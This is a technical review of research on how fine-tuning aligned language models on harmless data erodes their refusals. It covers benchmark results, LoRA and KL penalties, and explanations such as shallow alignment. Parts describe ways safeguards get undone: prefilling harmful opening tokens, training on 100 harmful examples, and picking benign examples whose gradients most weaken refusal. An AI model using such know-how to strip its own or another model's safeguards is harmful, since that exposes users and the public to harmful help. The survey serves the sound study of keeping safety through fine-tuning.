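# Fine-tuning that preserves alignment without separate base and aligned model versions

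## Base models, aligned models and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into one that knows their products or writes in their format. The general model has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that refusal even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. This is usually called safety degradation or, as here, alignment erosion.

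In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues imagine a firm that builds a tutor for high-school students. The firm picks a chat model that refuses dangerous requests, trains it on its own lesson notes and worked answers, and checks that the lessons are good. It doesn't recheck the refusals because it didn't mean to change them. Then a student asks for something the original model would have refused, and the tutor provides it.

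The loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data is easy to reproduce. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused. After training on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it began its reply with advice to research the bank's security. When it was instead given the same amount of training on grade-school maths problems, it still refused. Neither dataset contained anything condoning bank robbery, so harmless content alone doesn't determine whether a model keeps refusing.

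### From text predictor to assistant

A base model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and has had no alignment training. It may treat an instruction as a passage to continue, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small Mistral model. Developers turn a base model into an aligned model, one that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, in two broad steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early aligned model. Its developers assembled about 13,000 prompts for this step and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers. The second step is preference training, which uses comparisons between answers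 to the same prompt. InstructGPT's developers trained a separate reward model to predict the contractors' rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared answers.

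None of these methods is specific to refusal. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and left the harder trade-off for later work. A model learns to refuse because someone puts refusals in its training data. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes using a system prompt to get the model to write a refusal, then making that refusal the preferred answer in a DPO pair.

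Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, give a sense of how much changes between the two versions. On PolyTox, a multilingual safety test where lower is safer, the base version of Llama 3.1 scored 48.2 and the instruction-tuned version 4.4. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the scores were 45.9 and 7.0. The safety came at a price in Olmo's case: its score on a test of wrongly refused harmless prompts rose from 3.0 to 52.5, while Llama's went only from 2.1 to 4.6. (A base model's low score there earns it little credit, since it often produces no usable answer at all.)

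Base and aligned models are a little less distinct than their names suggest. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instruction data and reasoning traces in the last part of base training to prepare the model for the alignment training that followed. Olmo 3 Base can still usefully be called a base model because it precedes that alignment training, but it was already trained on many questions with answers.

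### What fine-tuning minimises

A company's fine-tuning data consist of prompts and the answers it wants. Write θ for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. In the form that Qi and colleagues give, slightly simplified, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimises

**Σ −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)**

where the sum runs over all the training examples and p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer given the prompt. That probability is a product over tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36, and −log 0.36 is about 1.02 (with natural logarithms). If a training step lifts the first two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.9, the product becomes 0.486 and the loss falls to about 0.72. Training repeats this over batches of examples, nudging the weights each time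 in the direction that makes the desired answers more probable.

The formula has no term for refusal. The aligned weights θ appear only as the starting point, and the formula doesn't penalize distance from them. Two fine-tuned models that assign the same probabilities to the company's answers have the same loss, even if only one of them still refuses to help rob a bank.

The supervised stage of alignment uses the same loss but different data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a dataset that combines general instructions with safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with safe refusals. Lowering the loss on safety examples makes refusals more probable, but without them the loss measures only how well the model answers. The objective therefore does nothing to stop refusal from getting worse. This doesn't yet explain why it would get worse, since a model could learn to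 answer billing questions and leave its other behavior unchanged.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it leaves the company with a new model as large as the old one. Most of the experiments on alignment erosion in smaller open models use something cheaper, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*. A language model's layers contain large matrices of weights. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and learns an addition to it, so that the layer computes with

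**W + BA**

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. (In practice a constant also scales the product BA.) For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, less than 1% as many.

B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model behaves exactly like the aligned model when training begins. After training, the company can either keep the adapter as a separate small file or add BA to W once and run the result with no extra computation. Subtracting BA recovers W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues shrank the saved file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred customised versions take about 354 GB instead of the 35 TB needed for full copies.

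Fine-tuning can undo alignment even when the aligned weights W are frozen, because the model's outputs depend on W + BA, and a small BA can change behaviour a great deal. A rank-16 adapter on the attention layers alone removed the bank-robbery refusal.

### Reference models and KL divergence

If the plain objective puts no price on drifting away from the aligned model, one obvious fix is to add a price. This needs a reference model: a frozen copy of the aligned model that the model in training has to stay close to. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the two models give to possible outputs. For a fine-tuned model p and a reference q, it is

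**KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]**

summed over the possible outputs y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, with a refusal or with the first line of a helpful answer. The reference model gives these openings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A fine-tuned model that gives 0.88 and 0.12 has a divergence of about 0.002. One that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, which is about 240 times as large. Training adds β times the divergence to the loss, where β sets how strict the constraint is. At β = 0.1, the shift to even odds adds about 0.05, so it still lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than that.

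The KL penalty against a reference model comes from preference training, where it has a different purpose. There the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the penalty keeps the model being trained from drifting so far that the reward model's predictions become unreliable. Not every pipeline uses the penalty; the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 has none, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

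A penalty of this kind applies only to the prompts on which it is computed during training. A fine-tuned model can match its reference almost perfectly on a thousand billing questions and still diverge from it on a question about weapons. The penalty also requires running a second model during training, though LoRA reduces this burden because the frozen weights, without the update BA, serve as the reference.

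### Measuring refusal, and too much of it

The basic measure of alignment erosion is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Papers also call it attack success rate or harmfulness rate. Qi and colleagues built one of the standard tests, which later papers call HEx-PHI. They drew up 11 categories of prohibited use from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and collected 30 requests for each, 330 in all. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, so answers that scored 4 do not count towards it.

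Cao and colleagues measure harmful compliance differently. Two language models judge each answer as refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative without the help requested), compliance or incoherent text. The harmful compliance rate is the share of answers that the main judge labels as compliance. They also draw their requests from different collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. A rate of 20% in two papers may therefore describe rather different models, and the safest comparisons are between a model before and after fine-tuning under the same judge.

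A low harmful compliance rate is not enough, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero and is useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*. Their test measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which often resemble harmful ones. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and violent verbs with harmless targets (killing a Python process). It also has 200 unsafe counterparts to identify models that answer everything.

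When the test came out, Meta's Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. An early Mistral chat model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. A model's refusal rate on safe prompts is therefore hard to interpret without its refusal rate on unsafe ones, and vice versa.

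Alpaca and Dolly are common choices for the harmless training data. Alpaca is a collection of general instructions with answers, generated with a closed commercial model. Dolly is a similar collection written by employees of the software company Databricks. Both cover ordinary requests such as explaining, listing and summarising, and neither is designed to teach refusal. Training on them is benign fine-tuning, because the data contains no harmful content and there is no intent to weaken safety. They stand in for a company's own data but are fairly generic. A real customer's dataset may be much narrower, more like the maths problems that did not change the bank-robbery refusal.

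### Two meanings of "base model"

The model that fine-tuning starts from matters as much as the data, but papers use "base" for different starting points. Ettinger and colleagues use it for the model before any post-training, as this report does. Other papers use it for whatever model their fine-tuning begins with. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses it for Google's Gemma 3 1B IT, where "IT" stands for "instruction-tuned". Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" for a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning.

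Whether fine-tuning starts from a base model or an aligned one can change what a result means. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained the original LLaMA, a base model, on Alpaca and found that it answered some requests for help with crimes. That model had no trained refusals to lose. Qi and colleagues used the same kind of data to train Llama-2-7b-Chat, which had already been trained to refuse, so any new compliance with harmful requests is a loss of alignment. When Bianchi and colleagues add safety examples, they teach refusal for the first time, which is a different problem from protecting existing refusals, even if the training files look identical.

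### Three separate demands

The tutoring firm wants to keep alignment, which means no rise in harmful compliance, no jump in over-refusal, and a tutor that still teaches well. A method can achieve one of these while sacrificing another. Methods either protect alignment during fine-tuning (preservation) or repair it afterwards (restoration).

Another goal is to **use little extra data**. Most companies can't repeat the original alignment training. The supervised stage for Olmo 3's Instruct model used about 2.2 million examples, and its preference stage used another 260,000 pairs. Only some of this data concerns safety, but 1,600 examples were enough to undo the bank-robbery refusal.

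The firm also wants a method that needs only one model version. Many remedies require both a base (or task-tuned) model and a separate aligned one, whether in storage, during training or at run time. Sometimes the second version isn't available. Alibaba, for example, released Qwen 3 32B without its base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data requires only the aligned model, but somebody has to find or write the examples. A KL penalty can work without new answers, but it needs the reference model's outputs throughout training.

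## How much refusal is lost when the training data are harmless

Alignment erosion is unintended, and it can affect other aligned behaviour as well as refusal. Fine-tuning a model on purpose to remove its safeguards is a separate problem, which takes far less data and does far more damage. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow but harmful training data make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, is also a separate problem.

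Any model can forget old skills while it learns a new one, but refusal seems to go first. If refusal faded at the same rate as everything else, the tutoring firm would probably notice, because its tutor would get worse at algebra too. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to a chat model's weights. At a noise level that wiped out the model's refusals, its general helpfulness was still declining only slowly. Adding noise isn't the same as training, but experiments with real fine-tuning also suggest that refusal goes first.

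### The original measurements

The figures that later work usually starts from date from 2023. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models of that time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data. Training on Alpaca took GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful compliance rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on Dolly took it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama went from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. It also went from 0% to 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching language models to discuss images. (The starting rates differ a little because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which stayed the same before and after training.)

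These increases are large, but the fine-tuned models were still far from complying with every harmful request. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on the judge's 1-to-5 scale from 1.29 to 2.47, and Llama's from 1.05 to 1.79. The models complied more often with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other requests, whichever model and dataset the researchers used.

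The learning rate and batch size both affected how much refusal was lost. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples each update averages over. A high learning rate with small batches produces large, erratic updates. For Llama, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended values, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, so careless training doesn't explain their main results. When they raised the learning rate to 0.00005 and cut the batch size to 64, 32 or 16, harmful compliance generally rose further. Extra epochs didn't reliably increase it. OpenAI's customers couldn't adjust either setting, because the fine-tuning service let them choose only the number of epochs.

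### A hundred examples

Newer models can lose far more refusal after training on far less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on between 100 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They compared full fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter of rank 32. They also made versions of both models with extra safety training, one using 256 safety examples and the other about 10,000. These versions started with a harmful compliance rate of zero. A language model judged the answers to the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, and each figure below is the average of two runs on Alpaca.

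| Starting model | Before | Full training, 100 examples | Full training, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
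| Qwen + 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen + 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Full training on 100 harmless examples took the released Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4% in only 25 weight updates (five epochs with a batch size of 20). The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples started at a perfect 0% but ended up worse than the model without them. Training on Dolly had much the same effect as training on Alpaca, taking the released Llama to 66.9% and the released Qwen to 73.6%. A Llama version that learned to refuse through DPO went from 0% to 67.0%, so the problem isn't confined to models that learned refusal by imitation.

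The full-training recipe looks harsh, though, so the 75% figure is better evidence of what careless training can do than of what a competent firm should expect. The released Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after those 100 examples. After 5,000 it was 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. A firm that saw these scores would discard the model. The learning rate of 0.00005 and batch size of 20 were also close to the aggressive settings that Qi and colleagues had already found to be worse than the recommended ones.

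Qwen's loss of refusal is harder to attribute to general forgetting. After 100 examples, its MMLU score had fallen from 74.3 to 69.7 and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, by less than one point, but its harmful compliance had risen from 7.3% to 63.6%. Guo and colleagues also compared refusal with a skill they had just taught the models, answering science questions. A hundred Alpaca examples cut accuracy on that skill from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. Both models lost much more of their refusal than of this skill, and ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal.

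The measured loss of refusal also depends on the test. On StrongReject, a different set of harmful requests, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples resisted 90.5% of requests before training on 100 harmless examples and 47.0% afterward. But the released model had resisted 44.8%. By this measure, the harmless data only cancelled the gain from the extra safety training, whereas on HEx-PHI they left the model far less safe than the released one.

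LoRA gave a different result at small scale. After 100 examples, the released Llama's harmful compliance was 2.4%, slightly lower than before, and its MMLU score had barely moved (68.2). After 5,000 examples, harmful compliance had reached 44.8%, while MMLU was still 65.3. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper, because an owner who checked only the model's general ability would see little sign of the problem. But the same training left Qwen's harmful compliance at 9.1%, less than two points above where it started.

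The LoRA runs used a learning rate four times as high as the full-training runs and a batch size of 32, so the two setups differ in more than the number of trainable weights. It's fair to conclude that this LoRA recipe did less damage than this full-training recipe, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from LoRA itself.

### Is the training recipe to blame?

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause most of the loss of refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 8 on each of two graphics cards. The fine-tuned model complied with 16.0% of 520 harmful requests. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before updating the weights and so works much like a larger batch. They gave runs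 that learned more slowly extra epochs to catch up.

With Dolly, the best settings cut harmful compliance to 4.6%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the model hadn't stayed safe simply by learning less. With Alpaca, harmful compliance fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 4.98 to 4.67.

This is good evidence that settings matter a lot. It doesn't show that the 2023 findings were an artefact, since Qi and colleagues had used the same learning rate with a much larger batch and still measured 12.1% on Dolly, though with a different judge and different requests. Other models still complied with many harmful requests after the settings were tuned. The rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3. A firm can also find safer settings only if it tests refusals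 after each trial run, which the tutoring firm didn't do.

The main figures also come from keyword matching, which counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "illegal", but also "Hello!". An answer that called bank robbery illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe. When GPT-4o scored the Dolly answers from 1 to 5, the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with the better settings, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the keywords.

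The choice of data provides a stronger argument that fine-tuning need not weaken refusal, because a large set of ordinary instructions can leave it almost unchanged without special precautions. In the same comparison that gave 16.0% for Dolly, Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a Microsoft collection of instructions with detailed answers, and measured 0%. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%. Both models scored higher on MT-Bench than the one trained on Dolly. ORCA was slightly more similar to a set of safety data than Dolly or Alpaca was, but the similarity was so low that the researchers doubt it fully explains the result.

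### Averaging the weights during training

Kim and colleagues also propose a remedy, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. Training runs as usual and gives new weights θₜ after update t. Alongside them it maintains an averaged copy, which starts out equal to the aligned model and changes after each update:

**θ_EMA,t = η θ_EMA,t−1 + (1 − η) θₜ**

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the previous average is kept. The averaged copy is the finished model. The method needs memory for a second set of weights during training, but no safety examples or separate base model.

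In the reported results, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly with EMA complied with 2.7% of harmful requests and scored 4.33 on MT-Bench, close to the 4.46 of ordinary fine-tuning. On Alpaca, it complied with 3.1% and scored 5.38. Mixing in safety examples instead led to higher compliance, at 4.8% on Dolly and 9.8% on Alpaca. EMA also reduced harmful compliance from 63.5% to 3.1% for Qwen and from 49.0% to 1.5% for Phi. It was less effective on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, reducing Qwen's compliance only from 83.1% to 70.6%.

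It's hard to see from the formula why the method works so well. After t updates, the original aligned weights make up a share of ηᵗ of the average. At η = 0.25, which gave the 2.7% figure in the comparison of settings, that share is about 0.1% after five updates and one millionth after ten. After an epoch on Dolly, which takes around 900 updates, the average should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned model. Even η = 0.01, which retains only 1% of the previous average at each step, reportedly cut harmful compliance from 16.0% to 10.2%. The paper also gives η as 0.1 in its description of the set-up. Perhaps the code does something the formula omits. The measurements may well be right, but someone who implements the printed formula may not reproduce them.

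### Gentle training that still loses refusals

Kim and colleagues found that LoRA reduced Llama's harmful compliance on Dolly from 16.0% to 3.7%, but small, stable updates are not always enough to protect alignment. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, with five runs for each pairing. They used LoRA with a low learning rate (0.00002) and a fairly large batch size (64), and harmful compliance still rose substantially in every case.

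The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and the increase is weaker evidence that fine-tuning eroded alignment.

A control experiment helps rule out LoRA itself as the cause. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written. Training Llama on its own answers raised harmful compliance far less than training it on the original ones, and after one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model was safer than before training. Since the training procedure was the same for both sets of answers, the damage must depend largely on their content or style.

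The five runs differed only in their random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples, yet after four epochs on Dolly, Llama's harmful compliance could be 73% or 82%. A nine-point gap between two methods, each tried once, may therefore be due to chance. Seed variation is far too small to explain Qwen's jump from 7% to 64%, but it could explain many of the differences between competing remedies.

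### Different adapters, different models

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared LoRA with three other methods that fine-tune a model while its original weights stay frozen. IA3 trains a few vectors that scale signals inside the model. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train artificial tokens placed before the user's prompt. The researchers used all four methods to fine-tune chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two collections of harmless conversations, with about 21,000 examples from each.

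The share of safe answers to the HEx-PHI requests fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points across 235 fine-tuned models, a change that was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 tended to leave models slightly safer. Prompt-Tuning and especially P-Tuning tended to make them less safe, which is a bit surprising because learned prompt tokens don't alter the model's layers.

The starting model also mattered. Google's Gemma 7B got worse in all 11 categories of harm and was the only model with a significant average decline, while Qwen2.5 improved slightly. Mistral's results varied most, but the model had no specific safety training and gave safe answers to only 55% of the requests before fine-tuning, compared with 94% for Llama 3.

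Taraghi and colleagues found that training settings made little difference, even when they raised the learning rate fifty-fold, from 0.00002 to 0.001. This result isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' apparently conflicting one, because Taraghi and colleagues trained small adapters, while Kim and colleagues changed all the weights in their main experiments. Taraghi and colleagues discarded 29 of their 264 models before the analysis, 10 because their outputs broke down and 19 because they had become much worse at conversation. The breakdowns came mainly from high learning rates and from particular combinations of method and dataset. Discarding the 29 models makes sense for studying models that people might use, but it could hide some of the damage that a high learning rate does.

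Safety fell significantly when Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, so the results from the 235 models don't show that adapters are generally harmless. The fall wasn't significantly different from that in matching runs on conversations, so it doesn't justify concluding that code is especially dangerous.

### Narrow tasks and misleading scores

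Other experiments used narrower data, closer to what a company might have. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose training settings as a practitioner would, by how well the model performs its new task. They used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen3 chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that included school maths, science questions and yes-or-no reading questions.

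Harmful answers generally became more common in the first epoch or two and then less common again. By the last epoch, when the models were usually best at their new task, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was rather unsafe at first, became safer. Only the smallest Llama became less safe on average. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a firm that stops training after one epoch as a precaution may be stopping when its model is least safe.

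This result may not hold elsewhere. In the runs by Fraser and colleagues, harmful compliance either kept rising over five epochs or stayed high. They used different data and judged whether the model had fulfilled the request, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge whether the answer was harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to models trained on Alpaca, the two didn't agree well.

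Narrow training can also make a model's safety appear to erode when it hasn't. Some of the Qwen models were trained on data in which every answer was a single letter or word. They lost the ability to hold a conversation and began to answer harmful requests with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, but a reply of "B" to a request for help with a crime provides no help, even though it isn't a refusal.

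Counting refusals by keyword can overstate how much refusal is lost. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used LoRA to adapt three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance, and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't". After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to comply with 70.2% of harmful requests, which the first version of the paper reported as a collapse. But the model had started writing its refusals with curly apostrophes, which the search didn't recognise. After Paramkusham corrected for this, the compliance rate was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before fine-tuning.

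The corrected results are much milder than those from full training on Alpaca. TinyLlama, one of the three models, refused nothing even before fine-tuning. In the other two, harmful compliance rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, including runs on deliberately distorted versions of the data. Legal training barely changed it in either model. In Gemma-2 2B, it rose from 1.5% to 2.2% after training on 15,000 legal examples. The largest increase was in the same model, which reached 11.8% after training on 9,502 medical questions, most of them multiple-choice exam items.

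## Why harmless training weakens refusal

The fine-tuning loss doesn't constrain refusal, but that doesn't explain why refusal changes so often or why it usually gets worse. Researchers have proposed five explanations. Some are compatible because they concern different parts of the same process, but each has consequences that experiments can test.

### Alignment in the first few words

The simplest explanation is that alignment is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Fine-tuning would then only have to change those words to undo it.

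*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2024) compared Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model with its base model. For each token in the chat model's answers to 1,000 prompts, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked that token. It was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements mostly involved stylistic words ("Thank", "However") and refusal words ("sorry", "cannot"), and they became smaller as an answer went on.

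Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar comparison using harmful answers to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. They measured the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of these answers. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

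Llama-2-7B-Chat writes its reply one token at a time, and the first two or three tokens largely determine whether it refuses a harmful request. When a user asks how to break into someone's house, for example, alignment makes "I" a very likely first token and "Sure" a very unlikely one. After "I", the next token is nearly always "cannot" or "apologize"; the model opened with one of these two phrases for 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests. After "I cannot", the words "fulfill your request" are likely to follow. The base model would probably continue in much the same way from that point, because ordinary text contains many refusals and few of them are followed by the help that was refused.

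If the reply starts with "Sure" instead, shallow alignment has little to offer, because it has hardly changed what follows such an opening. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly a product:

**p(harmful answer) = p(compliant opening) × p(harmful continuation | compliant opening)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aligned model has a 0.02 probability of opening compliantly, and a 0.9 probability of continuing harmfully after such an opening. The probability of both is 0.018. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant opening to 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged, the probability of both rises to 0.54.

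Qi and colleagues tested how the start of an answer affects the rest by writing the start themselves. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, but this fell to 2.1% when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. When they started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

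Ordinary alignment training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse in the next sentence. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises answers the model writes itself, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

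Fine-tuning can also quickly change how a model begins its answers. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, six weight updates raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities shifted most at the first few tokens. Harmless data seem to affect the same tokens. Training on summaries of conversations raised harmful compliance to 23.4%, but only to 3.2% when a penalty kept the model's probabilities for the first five tokens of each answer close to the aligned model's.

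Restoring the refusal at the start of an answer isn't always enough. Guo and colleagues took the two Llama versions with extra safety training, both of which had lost most of their refusals after 100 Alpaca examples, and made every answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 extra safety examples. The version with 256 still gave harmful help after the refusal phrase 34.9% of the time, down from 85.7% without the phrase.

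Shallow alignment also doesn't explain why only some datasets weaken refusal. The answers in most instruction datasets presumably begin by complying with the request, yet fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened Llama 2's refusals and fine-tuning on ORCA didn't.

### Examples that conflict with refusal

Some harmless examples may push the weights in a direction that also makes harmful answers more likely. Suppose a model takes one training step on a harmless example z, and let z′ be a harmful request with a harmful answer. For a small step, the loss on z′ falls by about

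**η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩**

where η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A positive value means that learning the harmless answer also teaches the model a little of the harmful one.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly. They averaged the gradients for harmful answers to ten harmful requests, then did the same for safe answers. An example's score was its gradient's similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the safe one. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer because those gave more informative gradients, which is consistent with shallow alignment.

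He and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time. The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 66.5%, about as much as 100 openly harmful examples did (65.8%). A random 100 raised it to 13.0%, and the lowest-scoring 100 to 3.8%. The ranking was less reliable on Dolly, where the highest-scoring examples gave 53.3%, but the lowest-scoring gave 17.5%, more than a random set's 8.2%. The Dolly results also varied a lot from run to run. The scoring method needed the comparison with safe answers. When Alpaca examples were scored only by their similarity to harmful ones, the lowest-scoring set gave 53.1%, more than the highest-scoring set's 46.6%.

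Many of the high-scoring examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, and someone checking a dataset for harmful content would see nothing suspicious in them.

If conflicting examples are the main cause, a firm could keep refusal intact by leaving them out. Guo and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its two versions with extra safety training. They selected the 100 least conflicting Alpaca examples by He and colleagues' method, and another 100 by a method from Guan and colleagues (2025), who had found that harmless examples with unusual gradients do disproportionate damage. Full training on each set gave these rates of harmful compliance:

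| Starting model | Random 100 | Least conflicting 100 (He's ranking) | Least conflicting 100 (Guan's ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama + 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama + 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict usually reduced harmful compliance, but even the best selection left it above 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much refusal is lost, but that ordinary drift in the weights is enough to cause the loss without it.

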